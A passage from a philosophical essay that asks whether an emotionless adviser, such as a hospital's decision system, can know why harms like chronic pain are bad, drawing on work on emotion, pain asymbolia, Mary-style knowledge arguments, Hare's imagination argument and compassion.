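To fear a dog, a person must see it, remember it, imagine it or think of it in some other way. Deonna and Teroni call the state that supplies an emotion with its object the emotion's cognitive base, and they ask what the base must contain for the emotion to be justified. If a woman's fear is justified only if she has already judged that the dog is a threat, or has had an unemotional impression of it as a threat, then her fear gives her no new evidence of the threat. At most it passes on the evidence she already had.

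Deonna and Teroni defend a less demanding account, which they call the simple view. The woman's fear is justified if she is aware of the dog's sharp teeth and erratic behaviour, because in the circumstances those features make it a threat. She need not have thought of them as threatening. How she would have reacted if things had been different shows that she is responding to a threat. In their example, Jane gets angry when someone steps on her foot. If she would also have been angry at a shove or at someone prying into her emails, but not if the person had apologised at once, we can reasonably say that she is angry at an offence.

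Emotion still seems to have a role on this account. A trodden foot, an hour's wait at the doctor's and a colleague's silence have almost nothing in common physically, so something must guide a person who applies the concept of an offence to all of them. The anger that each provokes could do this. But Deonna and Teroni suggest that if awareness of the teeth and the behaviour is enough to justify the fear, it may also be enough to justify the belief that the dog is a threat, in which case the fear again adds no evidence.

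An adviser can have the cognitive base without the emotion. It can read that the pain will wake the woman every night and keep her from working. Its verdicts could also respond correctly to the facts, so that it would withdraw its recommendation if it learned that doctors could relieve the pain completely. It would lack the common feeling that may help people group very different harms together, but it could study how people group them. Someone who thinks the adviser cannot judge new cases has to explain why studying this would not be enough.

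### Checking emotions against something else

People often decide that one of their emotions is mistaken. András Szigeti and Brady argue independently that to do this, people must have a way of knowing about value that does not depend on emotion. This objection bears more directly on the adviser than the others do, because if human beings have such a way of knowing, a mind without emotion might have it too. That possibility would not be enough to defend the adviser, since human beings may need emotions to notice what needs checking or to acquire the concepts they use to check it. But if there is no such way of knowing, whatever the adviser knows about the badness of harms must ultimately come from somebody's emotions.

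Szigeti thinks emotions are mental short cuts. When people have to decide how severely to punish a wrongdoer, they tend to go by how outraged they are. A raised risk of cancer alarms them more than a raised risk of a car accident, and this seems to affect which hazards they think most in need of regulation. Milona reports three arguments that Szigeti builds on this picture:

- A person may go on being afraid after judging that she is safe, so her judgement seems to come from something other than her fear.
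- People whose small contributions add up to serious pollution tend to feel no guilt, although what they do may be just as wrong as things that do make people feel guilty.
- Sophie, whom the Nazis force to choose which of her two children will live, may be unable to tell whether she feels guilt or regret, and she can still judge that she is not to blame.

Brady adds that fear starts on slight evidence, because a false alarm does an animal less harm than a missed predator. So people need a more discriminating way to tell which threats are real. He also thinks that emotions hold our attention on their objects, which leads us to look for reasons for and against what we feel. An experience that prompts us to look for reasons does not seem to be where justification stops.

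Milona tests whether the argument still looks good when "perception" replaces "emotion". Some perceptions persist after we have judged them mistaken. Nobody concludes from this that we can know about the physical world without the senses, because we correct perceptions using other perceptions and beliefs based on them. If a strawberry looks purple to someone, she suspects that something is wrong because all the strawberries she has seen were red.

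Milona thinks we correct emotions in the same way. Suppose a man strolls onto a bike path without noticing, and a cyclist shouts at him to move. The man is angry but immediately sees that he should not be, because he believes that it is good to look out for other people's safety. He may feel nothing in favour of this principle at that moment, but Milona thinks he formed it from his emotional responses to many earlier cases. People also know that their emotions are unreliable when they are drunk or facing criticism, much as they know not to trust their sense of taste just after brushing their teeth. Sometimes they defer to others. A youth who has repeatedly found that his mother knows better than he does what is good for him may refuse another beer on her advice, however attractive it seems.

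Milona answers the pollution example by noting that we know about protons through perception although nobody perceives a proton. Emotions are mostly about what matters to the person who has them, and we may have to work out impersonal facts about right and wrong from there. Suppose Philippa Foot was right that it is a conceptual truth that we have strong moral reasons to promote human welfare. Someone who has learned through emotion what is bad for people, and from chemistry what pollution does, can then work out that polluting is wrong. Milona concedes that sentimental perceptualists still need a detailed account of how we combine these pieces of knowledge.

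Milona argues against Brady that emotions tend to become more accurate as we learn more ordinary facts. For example, fear at a rustling in the leaves normally fades when we learn it was the wind. Milona prefers to compare emotions to guard dogs rather than smoke alarms, because a smoke alarm keeps ringing even when the cook has everything under control.

This defence succeeds, because the fact that we correct our emotions does not prove that we can know about value independently of emotion. Whether we can is still an open question, as one of Milona's own examples shows. A woman is afraid of a snake near her feet until she realises that it is a harmless corn snake. She did not need emotion to learn about snakes. But to conclude that the snake is no threat to her welfare, she also relies on beliefs about what would be bad for her, such as pain, and Milona says only that a sentimental perceptualist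 can hold that emotion supports those beliefs. Szigeti could deny that emotion supports them and accept the rest of the description. Their disagreement is therefore about how anyone knows the most basic truths about what is bad for people.

Milona's view also leaves more room than it first appears for the adviser to know what is bad. He compares testimony about value with testimony about the physical world. We can learn about a distant city from a traveller only because someone has perceived it, and we can learn what is bad from other people only because someone has had the relevant emotions. The person who is told need not have had them, just as someone who has never smelled Broad's ammonia can be told about its smell. The man on the bike path could write down the principle that corrected his anger, and the adviser could read it. But the youth presumably learned from some bad mornings of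 his own that his mother was right. An adviser that has never felt anything cannot test its informants that way, and would have to check them against one another.

### Could the experience be intellectual?

A philosopher can compare evaluative knowledge to perception and still deny that emotion is its source. In *Intellect vs. Affect*, Milona compares his own view with intellectual perceptualism, which Michael Huemer defends. Intellectual perceptualists hold that evaluative propositions, perhaps that intentional killing is wrong, can strike us as true without any feeling for or against, just as the proposition that two and three make five strikes us as true when we think carefully about it. On most versions of the view, this experience comes simply from understanding the proposition. Elijah Chudnoff thinks instead that we can be directly aware of abstract objects, such as circularity, and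 that we might be directly aware of values too.

If intellectual perceptualism is true, an adviser that is conscious but not sentient could have basic evaluative knowledge of its own, but an adviser with no experiences could not, because the view bases this knowledge on intellectual experiences. Some rationalists, however, think that understanding alone is enough to justify basic evaluative beliefs, and they would have no reason to require experience.

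Philosophers have argued over intellect and affect since the seventeenth century, with little sign of agreement. Sentimentalists say that only their view properly explains why evaluative judgements tend to move us, and rationalists offer other explanations. Each side doubts, from introspection, that people have the experiences the other describes. John Balguy objected that people sometimes make well-founded moral judgements without any feeling that could justify them, and Gilbert Burnet wrote to Francis Hutcheson that affect was too variable to be a foundation.

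Milona proposes a new test, which is whether our most basic evaluative knowledge has to be of necessary truths, which hold in every possible situation, or can be of contingent truths, which could have been false. An experience that comes from understanding alone does not depend on what the actual world is like, so it is hard to see how it could inform us of anything contingent. But much of what we know about value is contingent. For example, Cindy ought to go to her daughter's ballgame, but she should stay home if her other child suddenly falls ill. Milona argues that perceptualists need experiences that can track such contingencies and need no others, and that they should therefore be sentimentalists.

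An intellectual perceptualist can say that Cindy combines a necessary principle with ordinary facts about her family. But the principle would have to allow for sick children and every other possible exception, and few parents could state it. The hospital's decision is even harder to explain this way, since it depends on how severe the pain will be and what the man does for a living, and nobody has a principle that turns such facts into a ranking. This is some evidence for Milona's view of how people judge, but much weaker evidence that no other kind of mind could judge by principles, particularly one that could work through any number of exceptions.

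### Irene on the ice

Most intellectual perceptualists rely on our understanding of evaluative propositions, so they have a problem if nobody can fully understand such propositions without having had emotions. Peter Goldie held a similar view. In a 2000 book, which Deonna and Teroni quote, he describes falling on ice. He had thought of ice as dangerous before, but afterwards he thought of it with fear, and he claimed that the content of his thought had changed as well as the accompanying feeling.

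Goldie (2002), in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, supports the claim by an analogy with Jackson's Mary. Blaiklock (2023) describes the example in detail. Irene is an ice scientist whose upbringing was so sheltered that she has never felt fear. She knows everything about the dangers of walking on ice, and she knows that people in danger are typically afraid and try to get away. Then, out on the ice, she feels fear for the first time.

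Irene already knew that the ice was dangerous, but now she learns what fear is like. Goldie thinks this also gives her a new way of thinking about danger, because to think of ice as dangerous is to think of it as meriting fear, and she now knows fear from experience. Her new way of thinking absorbs and transforms the old one, as when someone first sees a face in the moon. She can also imagine from the inside what other frightened people are going through.

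On Goldie's account, emotion adds a new way of thinking of a fact about the ice that is already known. If so, the adviser could know which ice is dangerous, and how dangerous, without ever having been afraid.

Brady doubts that there is even a new way of thinking. If I judge that something merits a feeling I remember, and later judge that it merits a feeling I am having now, I seem to have made the same judgment twice. Blaiklock agrees but points out that Irene, before her walk, has no such feeling to remember. The relevant comparison is between her thoughts before and after she first felt fear. Once she has been afraid, she can presumably think of danger in the new way while calm. If so, the knower must have felt fear at some point but need not feel it now.

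Blaiklock then asks what Irene's new understanding enables her to do. Mary can now recognise red things by looking and will seldom need her instruments. Irene can now pick out dangerous things by being afraid of them, but fear is so unreliable that she will still need her science. Her new ability adds to her old understanding without transforming it. Blaiklock compares her with Harriet, who has read everything about gold and is then handed a piece. Harriet learns what gold looks like, which is worth knowing, but many other things look like gold, so she will still need chemistry to identify it.

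Danger seems more like gold than like red, because it can be defined without mentioning fear. A thing is dangerous to someone if it is likely to damage her. "Fearsome" would suit Goldie better, since a thing is fearsome only if fear of it is appropriate. But a hospital can plan well for icy pavements without knowing whether fear of them is appropriate.

Irene also lacks much less than the adviser does. She has never been afraid, but the story doesn't imply that she has never been hurt, sad or pleased, so she may already know from experience why damage matters. Blaiklock accepts that a being with no emotional experience at all could not understand any concept like "shameful", but holds that a person who has never felt shame can understand it by imagination if they have had other emotions.

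These claims cover only concepts that we can explain by saying which emotion is appropriate, and "harm" may not be one of them. If a harm is something it is appropriate to be distressed about, an adviser with no emotions would not understand its own verdicts, even if they were all correct. If a harm is something that makes a person's life go worse, distress is not part of the definition, but someone who sides with Blaiklock can ask whether "worse" also has to be explained by an appropriate emotion.

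## What a first experience of pain teaches

A burnt hand hurts whether or not the person is also afraid, ashamed or indignant. If people learn from feeling what it is for a life to go worse, they probably learn it most directly from bodily pain. In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2009) asks what happens when someone first feels pain. Jackson's Mary inspired his argument, and Mørch describes a version of her that suits it in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*. This Mary knows the whole physiology of pain but has never felt any, perhaps because she was born unable to. She discovers a cure, gives it to herself and then badly burns her hand.

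One can reconstruct Kahane's argument in five steps:

1. Before the accident, Mary can know everything about pain that descriptions convey, including that people hate it, and she can know what she herself wants.
2. When she burns her hand, she gains new normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad or of what there is reason to do. She learns that a state that feels like this is bad and that she has a reason to avoid it.
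3. If internalism is true, her reasons depend on what she already desires.
4. What she has learned concerns how the burn feels, and she did not learn it by finding out what she already desired.
5. So internalism cannot explain her new knowledge.

### Why internalism is the target

Bernard Williams defended internalism about reasons. *The authority and politics of epiphanic experience* explains this as the view that certain facts are reasons for an agent because she has certain motivations. For example, the fact that the last train leaves at ten is a reason for a woman to hurry only if she wants to get home, or wants something else that catching the train would help her get.

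Suppose a dentist had offered to numb Mary's jaw before drilling, after her cure but before her burn. She would not have cared either way, because she had no idea what drilling felt like. After the burn, she would probably think she had had a good reason to accept the injection. It is hard to see how she could be right if her reasons depended on her desires at the time. Kahane thinks other theories that base reasons and values on our attitudes face a similar difficulty.

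Internalists have two replies. The first, to step four, is that on Williams's view an agent's motivations need not appear in her own thinking. The woman running for her train thinks about the time, not about her desire to get home. Similarly, Mary may think only about how the burn feels, but her new and very strong desire for it to stop may still be what makes the feeling a reason. The second reply, about the dentist, relies on a view many internalists hold, that a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were better informed. If Mary had known how drilling feels, she would have wanted the injection, so she had a reason to accept it.

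The second reply works only if people who learn how pain feels come to want to avoid it. Kahane can say that they want to avoid it because they have found out that it is bad. Mørch explains this desire without mentioning badness.

### Why people avoid pain

Mørch thinks that when Mary burns her hand, she comes to understand that people try to avoid pain because it feels like this. Unlike most explanations, this one seems to leave nothing further to ask. We can explain the laws of chemistry by the laws of physics, but nobody can say why the most basic laws of physics hold. Once Mary feels the pain, she does not wonder why something that feels like that would make people try to get away from it.

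One experience of pain also seems to be enough to predict how people will respond to it. Mørch imagines that Maya, who has never felt pain or heard that people avoid it, steps on a nail. Maya can immediately predict that she and anyone else who has this feeling will try to avoid it in future, unless they have some other motive. She could make the same prediction if she had trained herself to hold on to an electrified wire out of scientific interest, and so had never observed herself trying to let go.

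Mørch offers a reply to a sceptic who may suspect that Maya is only guessing. She thinks that if we suppose pain affects what we try to do because of how it feels, we cannot conceive of intense pain making us try to get more of it for its own sake. By contrast, even if we suppose that billiard balls have some power to affect one another, we can easily imagine them passing through each other. Mørch concludes that pain appears to have a real power to make us avoid it. She thinks that no physical knowledge explains any regularity so completely, and she uses this to argue against physicalism.

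An internalist could accept much of this. If the way pain feels makes everyone who has it want to escape it, then everyone who knew how it felt would have the kind of reason internalists accept. So Mørch's argument may help Kahane's opponents as much as it helps him.

Knowing why people avoid something is also different from knowing that it is bad. Mørch limits her claim to people who believe they can do something about their pain, because she allows that a paralysed person may stop trying to escape pain once convinced that nothing will work. But that person's pain is no less bad after they give up. Someone who understood only why pain makes people try to escape it would not understand what was bad about the paralysed person's situation.

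The hospital's adviser can learn by ordinary induction from thousands of records what Maya learned from a single nail. It can also learn how much money, time and mobility patients will give up for relief, which Maya cannot. Maya would have an advantage with a kind of pain that nobody has recorded only if she had felt that kind herself.

### That pain is bad, why it is bad, and how bad it is

The second step of Kahane's argument is about what Mary learns, which could be at least three things. She probably doesn't learn that pain is bad, because all her books already say so. The word "bad" also already meant something to her, since she had presumably been lonely or bored in her room. She may have only taken the badness of pain on trust, but people know many things that way.

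More plausibly, Mary learns why pain is bad. Mørch interprets Kahane as claiming that a person who first feels pain learns why it is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. To learn the second, Mary must also assume that other people's pain is similar to hers, since she has felt only her own. Whether she must then care about their pain is a separate question.

Lee's thesis in *Metaethical Experientialism* would explain how she could learn this from a burn. He holds that facts about what an experience is like entail facts about whether it is good or bad. So anyone who knows what extreme pain is like and has the concept of badness is in a position to know that extreme pain is bad. He invites doubters to press a hand against a hot skillet for several seconds and ask themselves whether anyone having exactly that experience would be having a bad one. Kinakin (2024) similarly argues in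 *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge* that we can know by introspection that an unpleasant pain is bad.

Lee's thesis contradicts the principle, which many philosophers accept and often associate with Hume, that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. A defender of the principle can say that the skillet acquaints us with a feeling and with our own desperate wish for it to stop, and that "this is bad" is a further judgement that we make very quickly. Lee admits that he may be unable to persuade someone who still doubts after the experiment. He treats his thesis as a natural starting point and asks whether any argument forces us to give it up.

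One objection is that some pains seem good, such as the burning of a hot curry or the ache of a deep massage. Lee answers that if these experiences are good, that too is because of how they feel. This is reasonable, but it means that one may have to know what the whole experience is like, not just that it hurts, to know whether it is bad.

Another objection is that pain only represents something as bad, as an experience of red represents something as red, and is not itself bad. Lee replies that there could then be pain when nothing bad was happening. He is surely right to find this implausible. A man who feels severe pain in a leg he lost years ago has nothing wrong with that leg, but something bad is happening to him. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, distinguishes the badness of pain from the badness of damage with the example of a torturer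 who drills into someone's tooth. The damage to the tooth is bad for the victim, who is probably also frightened, but the pain is bad in addition to both. Mary could have known from her books that the damage was bad.

Lee's thesis gives a sufficient condition for knowing that pain is bad, but leaves open whether there are other ways of knowing it. If someone asks the adviser why a year of chronic pain is bad, it can answer, correctly on Lee's own view, that it is bad because of how it feels. It can add that the patient will sleep badly and lose her job. Mary can point to her hand and say "because it feels like this", which the adviser cannot do, so her grasp of the answer is certainly better in some respect.

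Mary learns much less about how bad pain is. She knows how bad one burn was. Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that knowledge of what an experience is like can be more or less exact, so Mary may also have a rough idea of other severe pains. But she can't learn from a few minutes of pain what the tenth month of it is like for the woman in the hospital, who is exhausted and has stopped seeing her friends, and she learns nothing about losing a hand. She could already have learned from patients that a kidney stone is usually worse than a sprained ankle. She can now add her own burn to that ranking and compare other pains with it, but the rest of the ranking still comes from other people.

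### New skills and old facts

Lewis and Nemirow say that Mary gains only abilities when she first sees red, and they would say the same of pain. For Lewis, these abilities include predicting one's own behaviour. He wrote that someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily tell whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

Mørch thinks that this might account for Maya's prediction. Infants seem to have inborn expectations about how objects move, such as that objects won't act on each other at a distance, so evolution could also have given us an inborn expectation that people will avoid pain. But we can easily imagine action at a distance, and on reflection we find no reason why it should be impossible. With pain, by contrast, we seem to understand why people behave as they do, and Mørch doubts that anyone could have the ability to explain something without knowing a fact that explains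 it.

Mørch acknowledges that the ability reply is more effective against Kahane. A philosopher who does not believe in normative facts can say that Mary has become able to condemn pain with real feeling, or to urge people in earnest to prevent it. David Chalmers wrote that we can deny moral facts if we have to, but we cannot deny our experiences. Kahane finds this odd, because an experience seems to force us to recognize that pain is bad. But Chalmers could say that the experience forces Mary to recognize how unpleasant the burn is and how much she wants it to end, and a philosopher who denies normative facts can accept both.

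If the ability reply is right, the adviser is at a serious disadvantage from being unable to imagine pain only if it has no other way to make the comparisons that people make by imagining.

Other physicalists say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. David Papineau suggests that her new concept of pain contains a copy of the experience itself, so that she partly re-creates the experience whenever she uses the concept. Mørch objects that if the experience itself explained nothing, a copy of it would explain nothing either. John Perry compares concepts like Mary's with the concept "I". He imagines following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that the sack is in his own trolley. He stops looking and rearranges the sack. Mørch replies that the discovery changes what Perry does only because he also wants to avoid making a mess,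 whereas someone who feels pain needs no additional desire in order to try to get rid of it.

In Perry's example, he knew before he looked in his trolley that whoever had the torn sack was making a mess and ought to do something about it. He did not act because he did not know that he was the one making it. If the old-fact reply is correct, the adviser could be right about why the woman's pain is bad in much the same way, and lacking Mary's concept might affect what it was inclined to do more than what it knew.

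Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, argues that the replies to Jackson are more alike than they appear, because they all ultimately grant that a person who has a new experience really does gain knowledge. This seems true of pain as well, since hardly anyone would deny that Mary learned something when she burned her hand. But it doesn't follow that she should change any of the judgements about other people's injuries that she had reached from her books.

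### Pain that people do not mind

Everyone who tells Mary's story assumes that she hates the burn. Suppose instead that her cure works only partly, so she has the burning sensation but does not mind it. Hare (1964) asked whether this is possible, that is, whether someone could give a pain her full attention and still not dislike it in itself. He set aside the footballer who is concentrating on the game and does not notice his pain, and the person who dislikes her pain but accepts it for the sake of something else.

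Philosophers often cite patients who have had a prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. In *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, Goldstick (2023) quotes a 1948 report on ten dying patients who had the operation because nothing else relieved their pain. All ten indicated that they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. However, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane warns that philosophers tend to misreport the effects of lobotomy. The patients generally have no motivation to avoid or end their pain, but it is not clear that they are completely indifferent to it. According to *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, lobotomised people still pull away from pinches and pricks. Perhaps their pain is still unpleasant and they have only stopped worrying about it.

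Pain asymbolia, a neurological disorder, is better evidence. People with asymbolia say they feel pain but it does not bother them, and they do not pull away. If a doctor pricks one side of a patient's hand, the patient may laugh and offer the other. Nikola Grahek thinks asymbolia is the only clear-cut case in which someone feels pain without being in pain, according to Aydede's review of his book, *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*.

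Some scientists refuse to call anything "pain" if the person does not mind it. The anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher reported that many soldiers wounded at Anzio in the Second World War denied having any pain from their extensive wounds, although such patients complained as much as anyone else when a medic was clumsy with a needle. Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey thought it better to say that the soldiers felt no pain than that they had a pain that was not painful. Goldstick agrees that a sensation must be aversive to be called "pain". He may be right about the word, but the asymbolic patients, unlike the soldiers, report feeling something and recognise it as the sensation that used to hurt. Their behaviour, as well as what they say, is evidence that they do not mind it.

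Kahane cites a 1999 report of a patient with the opposite condition. The man, who had a brain lesion, felt something "clearly unpleasant" somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted to avoid it but could say nothing more about its quality, intensity or exact location. Grahek concludes that ordinary pain seems simple to the person who has it but consists of two feelings, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that either can occur alone. One unusual patient is not much evidence that the unpleasantness can occur without the sensation, although objectless anxiety may be a more familiar example of something similar.

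### What is bad in pain

The asymbolia cases appear to favour the internalist. If the sensation is harmless until someone dislikes it, it seems natural to say that pain is bad because we want it to stop. Mary would have acquired a reason when she acquired that desire, and the internalist would have nothing to explain.

Kahane accepts that the sensation by itself is neither good nor bad, but he rejects this conclusion. He thinks the badness lies in suffering, the whole state of having a sensation and disliking it. Dislike in this sense is felt, so suffering is bad because of how it feels, as people ordinarily suppose. He calls this the Experiential Dislike Theory. He argues that philosophers have overlooked it because they assume a bad feeling that is not a sensation must be a mere desire. But emotions are often felt too, and they are not sensations either.

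Kahane's main argument is that if dislike were only a desire with no feeling of its own, someone could have exactly the same total experience as a person in agony and not be suffering, or even be enjoying himself. Kahane thinks this makes no sense. He also points out that we can have desires without knowing it, but can hardly suffer without knowing it. Goldstick offers a rival explanation of this second point, suggesting that an immediate belief that one is in pain can itself be the desire for relief. A person then could not be mistaken in believing she was in pain, even if the dislike had no special feel.

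Kahane has a better argument against the internalist, about future pain. Suppose a man dislikes every pain while he has it but is indifferent to the pain he will have tomorrow. If pain gave us reasons only because we wanted it to stop, he would have no reason today to take a pill that would prevent tomorrow's pain. The internalist appealed to better information in Mary's case but cannot do so here, because this man already knows what pain is like. Kahane can say that the man has a reason to take the pill because tomorrow's suffering will feel bad. Some internalists will accept that the man has no such reason, but most people would find that much harder to believe than Kahane's theory.

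If Kahane is right about suffering, then in the story where Mary does not mind her burn, she learns what a certain sensation is like, as Jackson's Mary does when she sees a tomato, but she learns nothing about harm, including why burns are bad or why other people avoid them. Mørch and Lee would agree, because both use "pain" only for experiences that hurt.

It also follows that people can become acquainted with the badness of suffering without ever having felt bodily pain. Kahane doubts that all unpleasant experiences share one recognisable feel. He compares being unpleasant with being coloured, since blue and yellow look different but are both colours. If so, someone who had been badly seasick but had never been in pain would already know from experience why it is bad to suffer. She would still have to learn from other people that burns cause suffering, and how bad they are compared with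 other kinds of suffering. Even the original Mary may have learned less from her burn than the story suggests, if she had ever been miserable in her room.

The adviser is in a different position, because it has never found anything unpleasant. Suppose engineers gave it artificial skin, and whenever the skin burned, the adviser really felt a burning sensation and could say exactly where. If it did not mind the sensation, it would know no more than before about why the woman's year of pain would be bad for her.

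## Whether fully knowing another's suffering must move the knower

Suppose Mary hears about a colleague's scalded hand some weeks after her own burn, and she doesn't care. She knows what burns feel like and doesn't doubt that he is in pain, so it is hard to say what she has got wrong. Some philosophers think she must still be ignorant of something, because complete knowledge of suffering includes wanting it to stop. Sharon Street, whom Atiq quotes, says it would be the "Holy Grail" of secular metaethics to explain exactly what mistake a person makes when she contemplates other people's suffering and sees it as counting for nothing.

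If these philosophers are right, the hospital's adviser cannot know the woman's pain completely without being moved by it. Whether an unmoved adviser would give worse advice because it lacked complete knowledge depends on what such knowledge adds to ordinary knowledge, and defenders of the claim disagree about that.

### Imagining oneself in the victim's place

Suppose the hospital's manager knows that the woman would give up almost anything to avoid her year of pain. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argues that if the manager fully knows what that year is like for her, he must now want, as strongly as she does, not to go through it if he were in her place. He already has this preference, although it is about an imagined case. Being in her place includes having her body, character and desires as well as her illness.

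Hare bases this on an unusual view of the word "I", which he thinks partly expresses concern. On this view, thinking of the person who is about to go to the dentist as myself already involves wanting that person not to suffer. This does not fit the man in Kahane's argument who is indifferent to the pain he will have tomorrow, since he seems to know perfectly well who will be suffering. Hare would have to say that the man does not know this in the sense that moral thinking requires, which comes close to making Hare's claim true by definition.

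C. C. W. Taylor doubted that anyone can imagine being someone else, since nothing would count as Smith's being Napoleon. According to *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's ethics, Hare replied that the name "Smith" implies some of Smith's characteristics, while "I" implies none, except perhaps being a person. Smith can therefore think "if I were exactly like Napoleon" without contradicting himself.

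Some of what Hare says favours the adviser. He denies that imagination tells us what other people feel, and thinks we have to find that out in other ways, including by asking them. According to the same study, his later work treats preferences as dispositions to act, which need not be felt. So the adviser might have no affect and still acquire the preference that Hare requires. But it would also have to represent to itself what the pain would be like. Hare thinks people do this mainly by analogy with their own experiences, and the adviser has none.

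Even if Hare is right about what the manager must want, this may not influence what he does. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains the problem with an example. A professor wants to cycle to his office, with a preference of strength 4. Two students are waiting for him and would rather he drove, with strengths of 3 and 2. If he fully knows how they feel, by Hare's principle he also opposes cycling with a strength of 3 for the imagined case in which he is the first student, and with a strength of 2 for the case in which he is the second. Hare thinks he should now weigh these preferences as he would weigh conflicting wishes of his own. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he should drive.

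G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson object that these preferences do not conflict, because two of them are about situations that will never happen. If the professor cycles to work, he gets what he wants in the actual situation and frustrates none of his wishes about the imagined ones.

Hare can reply that a moral judgement has to apply to all three situations alike, so the professor must find one preference that he can hold about all of them. He could extend his wish to cycle to the imagined cases and see whether he still holds it. This gives the result Hare wants with one student but not with two, because the professor's preference of strength 4 outweighs the 3 in one imagined case and the 2 in the other, and the students' preferences are never added together. Persson suggests that the professor could instead pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as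 equally likely. The average of 4, −3 and −2 is −1/3, so he would drive. But Persson points out that this does not suit Hare, who wants moral thinking to use all the available facts.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg propose instead that the professor should replace his three preferences with a single uniform one while changing them as little as possible. If he measures the change as ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, the closest uniform preference is again the average. If he adds up the sizes of the differences, it may not be. Starting from 6, 0 and −3, for example, the first measure gives 1 and the second gives 0. Utilitarians care only about the total, and Rabinowicz admits that he cannot explain why a measure that gives extra weight to large differences should yield their answer.

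All these repairs require the professor to treat the three positions alike, and he does not learn to do that by finding out how the students feel. Hare accepts that a person can consistently refuse to make any moral judgements, though he thinks this would be imprudent. Such a person could know exactly how much the students minded waiting and still get on his bicycle.

Allan Gibbard, who named Hare's principle "Conditional Reflection", discussed with Hare what would happen if a perfectly informed thinker had idiosyncratic preferences. Suppose it strongly preferred that people endure pain bravely, even for the case where it was the patient. Full knowledge of the woman's year would give it an aversion to that year, but its preference for bravery might be stronger. The knowledge would then have moved the thinker without determining what it wanted on balance.

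### Sharing the very same aversion

Atiq's argument avoids the objection from Schueler and Persson because the aversion he describes is to the victim's actual pain. Like Kahane, he thinks suffering consists of a pain and a felt aversion to it, so his argument does not apply to pains that people do not mind. In Hare and Gardiner's *Pain and evil*, Hare says he has had such a pain, but people do not need to be rescued from pains they do not mind.

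On Atiq's view, the woman in the hospital is acquainted with her pain and with her aversion to it. Suppose her doctor could become acquainted with both, and so feel the woman's own pain and aversion, not just similar ones. Atiq argues that the doctor would then necessarily be averse to the woman's pain. The doctor could not observe the aversion with detachment, because to be directly aware of a felt aversion is to feel averse, and nothing in the feeling marks it as someone else's.

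To support this last point, Atiq cites Hume, who looked inside himself for a self and found only particular perceptions such as heat, love or pain. Readers who think Hume went too far can consider two people who share part of a brain and have a single headache, which each would feel as her own. Some people find this inconceivable, because a headache seems inseparable from the person who has it. Atiq answers that a headache seems to need somebody to feel it, but not any particular person.

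The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana may be a partial real case of someone knowing another's suffering without being moved by it. A band of tissue connects their brains. After a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt her sister's pain but that it had not hurt her. If she felt all of it, she is a counterexample to the claim that full knowledge of suffering must move the knower. Atiq thinks it more likely that she felt a milder pain or that the connection did not carry all the affect, since both girls eventually cried, but he is not sure what to make of the case.

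The argument shows only that the doctor would feel some motivation, which she might not act on if she wanted something else more. This limited conclusion is convincing, but mainly because Atiq includes the motivation in what the doctor knows. She comes to have the woman's aversion, which is already a motive, rather than learning a fact about the woman's pain that then moves her.

Atiq accepts that probably nobody has ever been acquainted with another person's suffering, and that it may be impossible. He thinks our lack of this knowledge can still explain our indifference, just as a theorem being unprovable can explain why a mathematician who tried to prove it won no prize. But if Mary has a friend who rushes to help the scalded colleague, the friend is not acquainted with his pain either, so this ignorance cannot explain why the friend cares and Mary doesn't. Atiq recognises this difficulty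 and turns to empathy to explain why the friend is better placed.

When the friend imagines the scald, she feels distress. She is acquainted only with her own distress, but Atiq thinks this approximates acquaintance with the colleague's suffering, because her distress is unpleasant and hard to bear, and because it may seem to her that she is feeling what he feels. Adam Smith described sympathy this way, as imagining oneself entering another person's body. Atiq thinks the friend earns credit as a knower by how she responds to her distress.

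### The wombat in the trap

Marshall (2018), in *Compassionate Moral Realism*, thinks that people can perceive other creatures' pains through compassion. Someone without compassion therefore lacks a kind of perception, however many facts she knows. Marshall's requirement is weaker than Atiq's because, according to Metapsychology's review of the book, the compassionate feeling only has to match or resemble the other creature's state.

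Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Compassionate Moral Realism* recounts Marshall's main example, in which Rahman and Rupert see a wombat struggling to free its leg from a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman and he wants to help, while Rupert steps back and watches with cool curiosity. Marshall says Rahman is "in touch" with the wombat's pain, meaning that he experiences the wombat in a way that reveals its pain to him.

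To show that being in touch is worth having, Marshall imagines that Leila, who is blind, learns to perceive the layout of a studio by echolocation. He would rather be in her position than know the layout from descriptions and be able to imagine it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that everyone shares this preference, and asks why being in touch should count as a better grasp of reality if, as Marshall allows, it need not improve anyone's beliefs.

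A more serious problem comes from Marshall's character Ruphurt, who sees the wombat and feels excruciating pain in his own healthy leg. His pain is more like the wombat's than Rahman's is, but it gives him no wish to help. Marshall replies that Ruphurt learns nothing about the wombat from his pain, because it is about his own leg. Marshall draws on a theory that treats pains as commands. The wombat's pain commands it to change the state of its foot, and Rahman's pain commands him to change the state of the same foot.

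But a command cannot be true or false, so it is unclear how having one could count as getting reality right. Marshall answers that the command belongs inside a description of what one must do to heed the wombat's pain. The reviewer points out that Ruphurt could do something similar by thinking that, for the wombat, it feels like *this*. He would then grasp the wombat's pain at least as well as Rahman, without being moved to help.

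This objection seems sound to me for knowledge of how the pain feels, and it points to a tension in Marshall's view.

The more closely a person's feeling resembles the victim's, the more it is about that person's own body and the less it directs them towards the victim. The reviewer also cites studies in which the emotions that led people to help were often slightly pleasant. If so, much real compassion may not resemble suffering.

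### A torturer who knows what hurts

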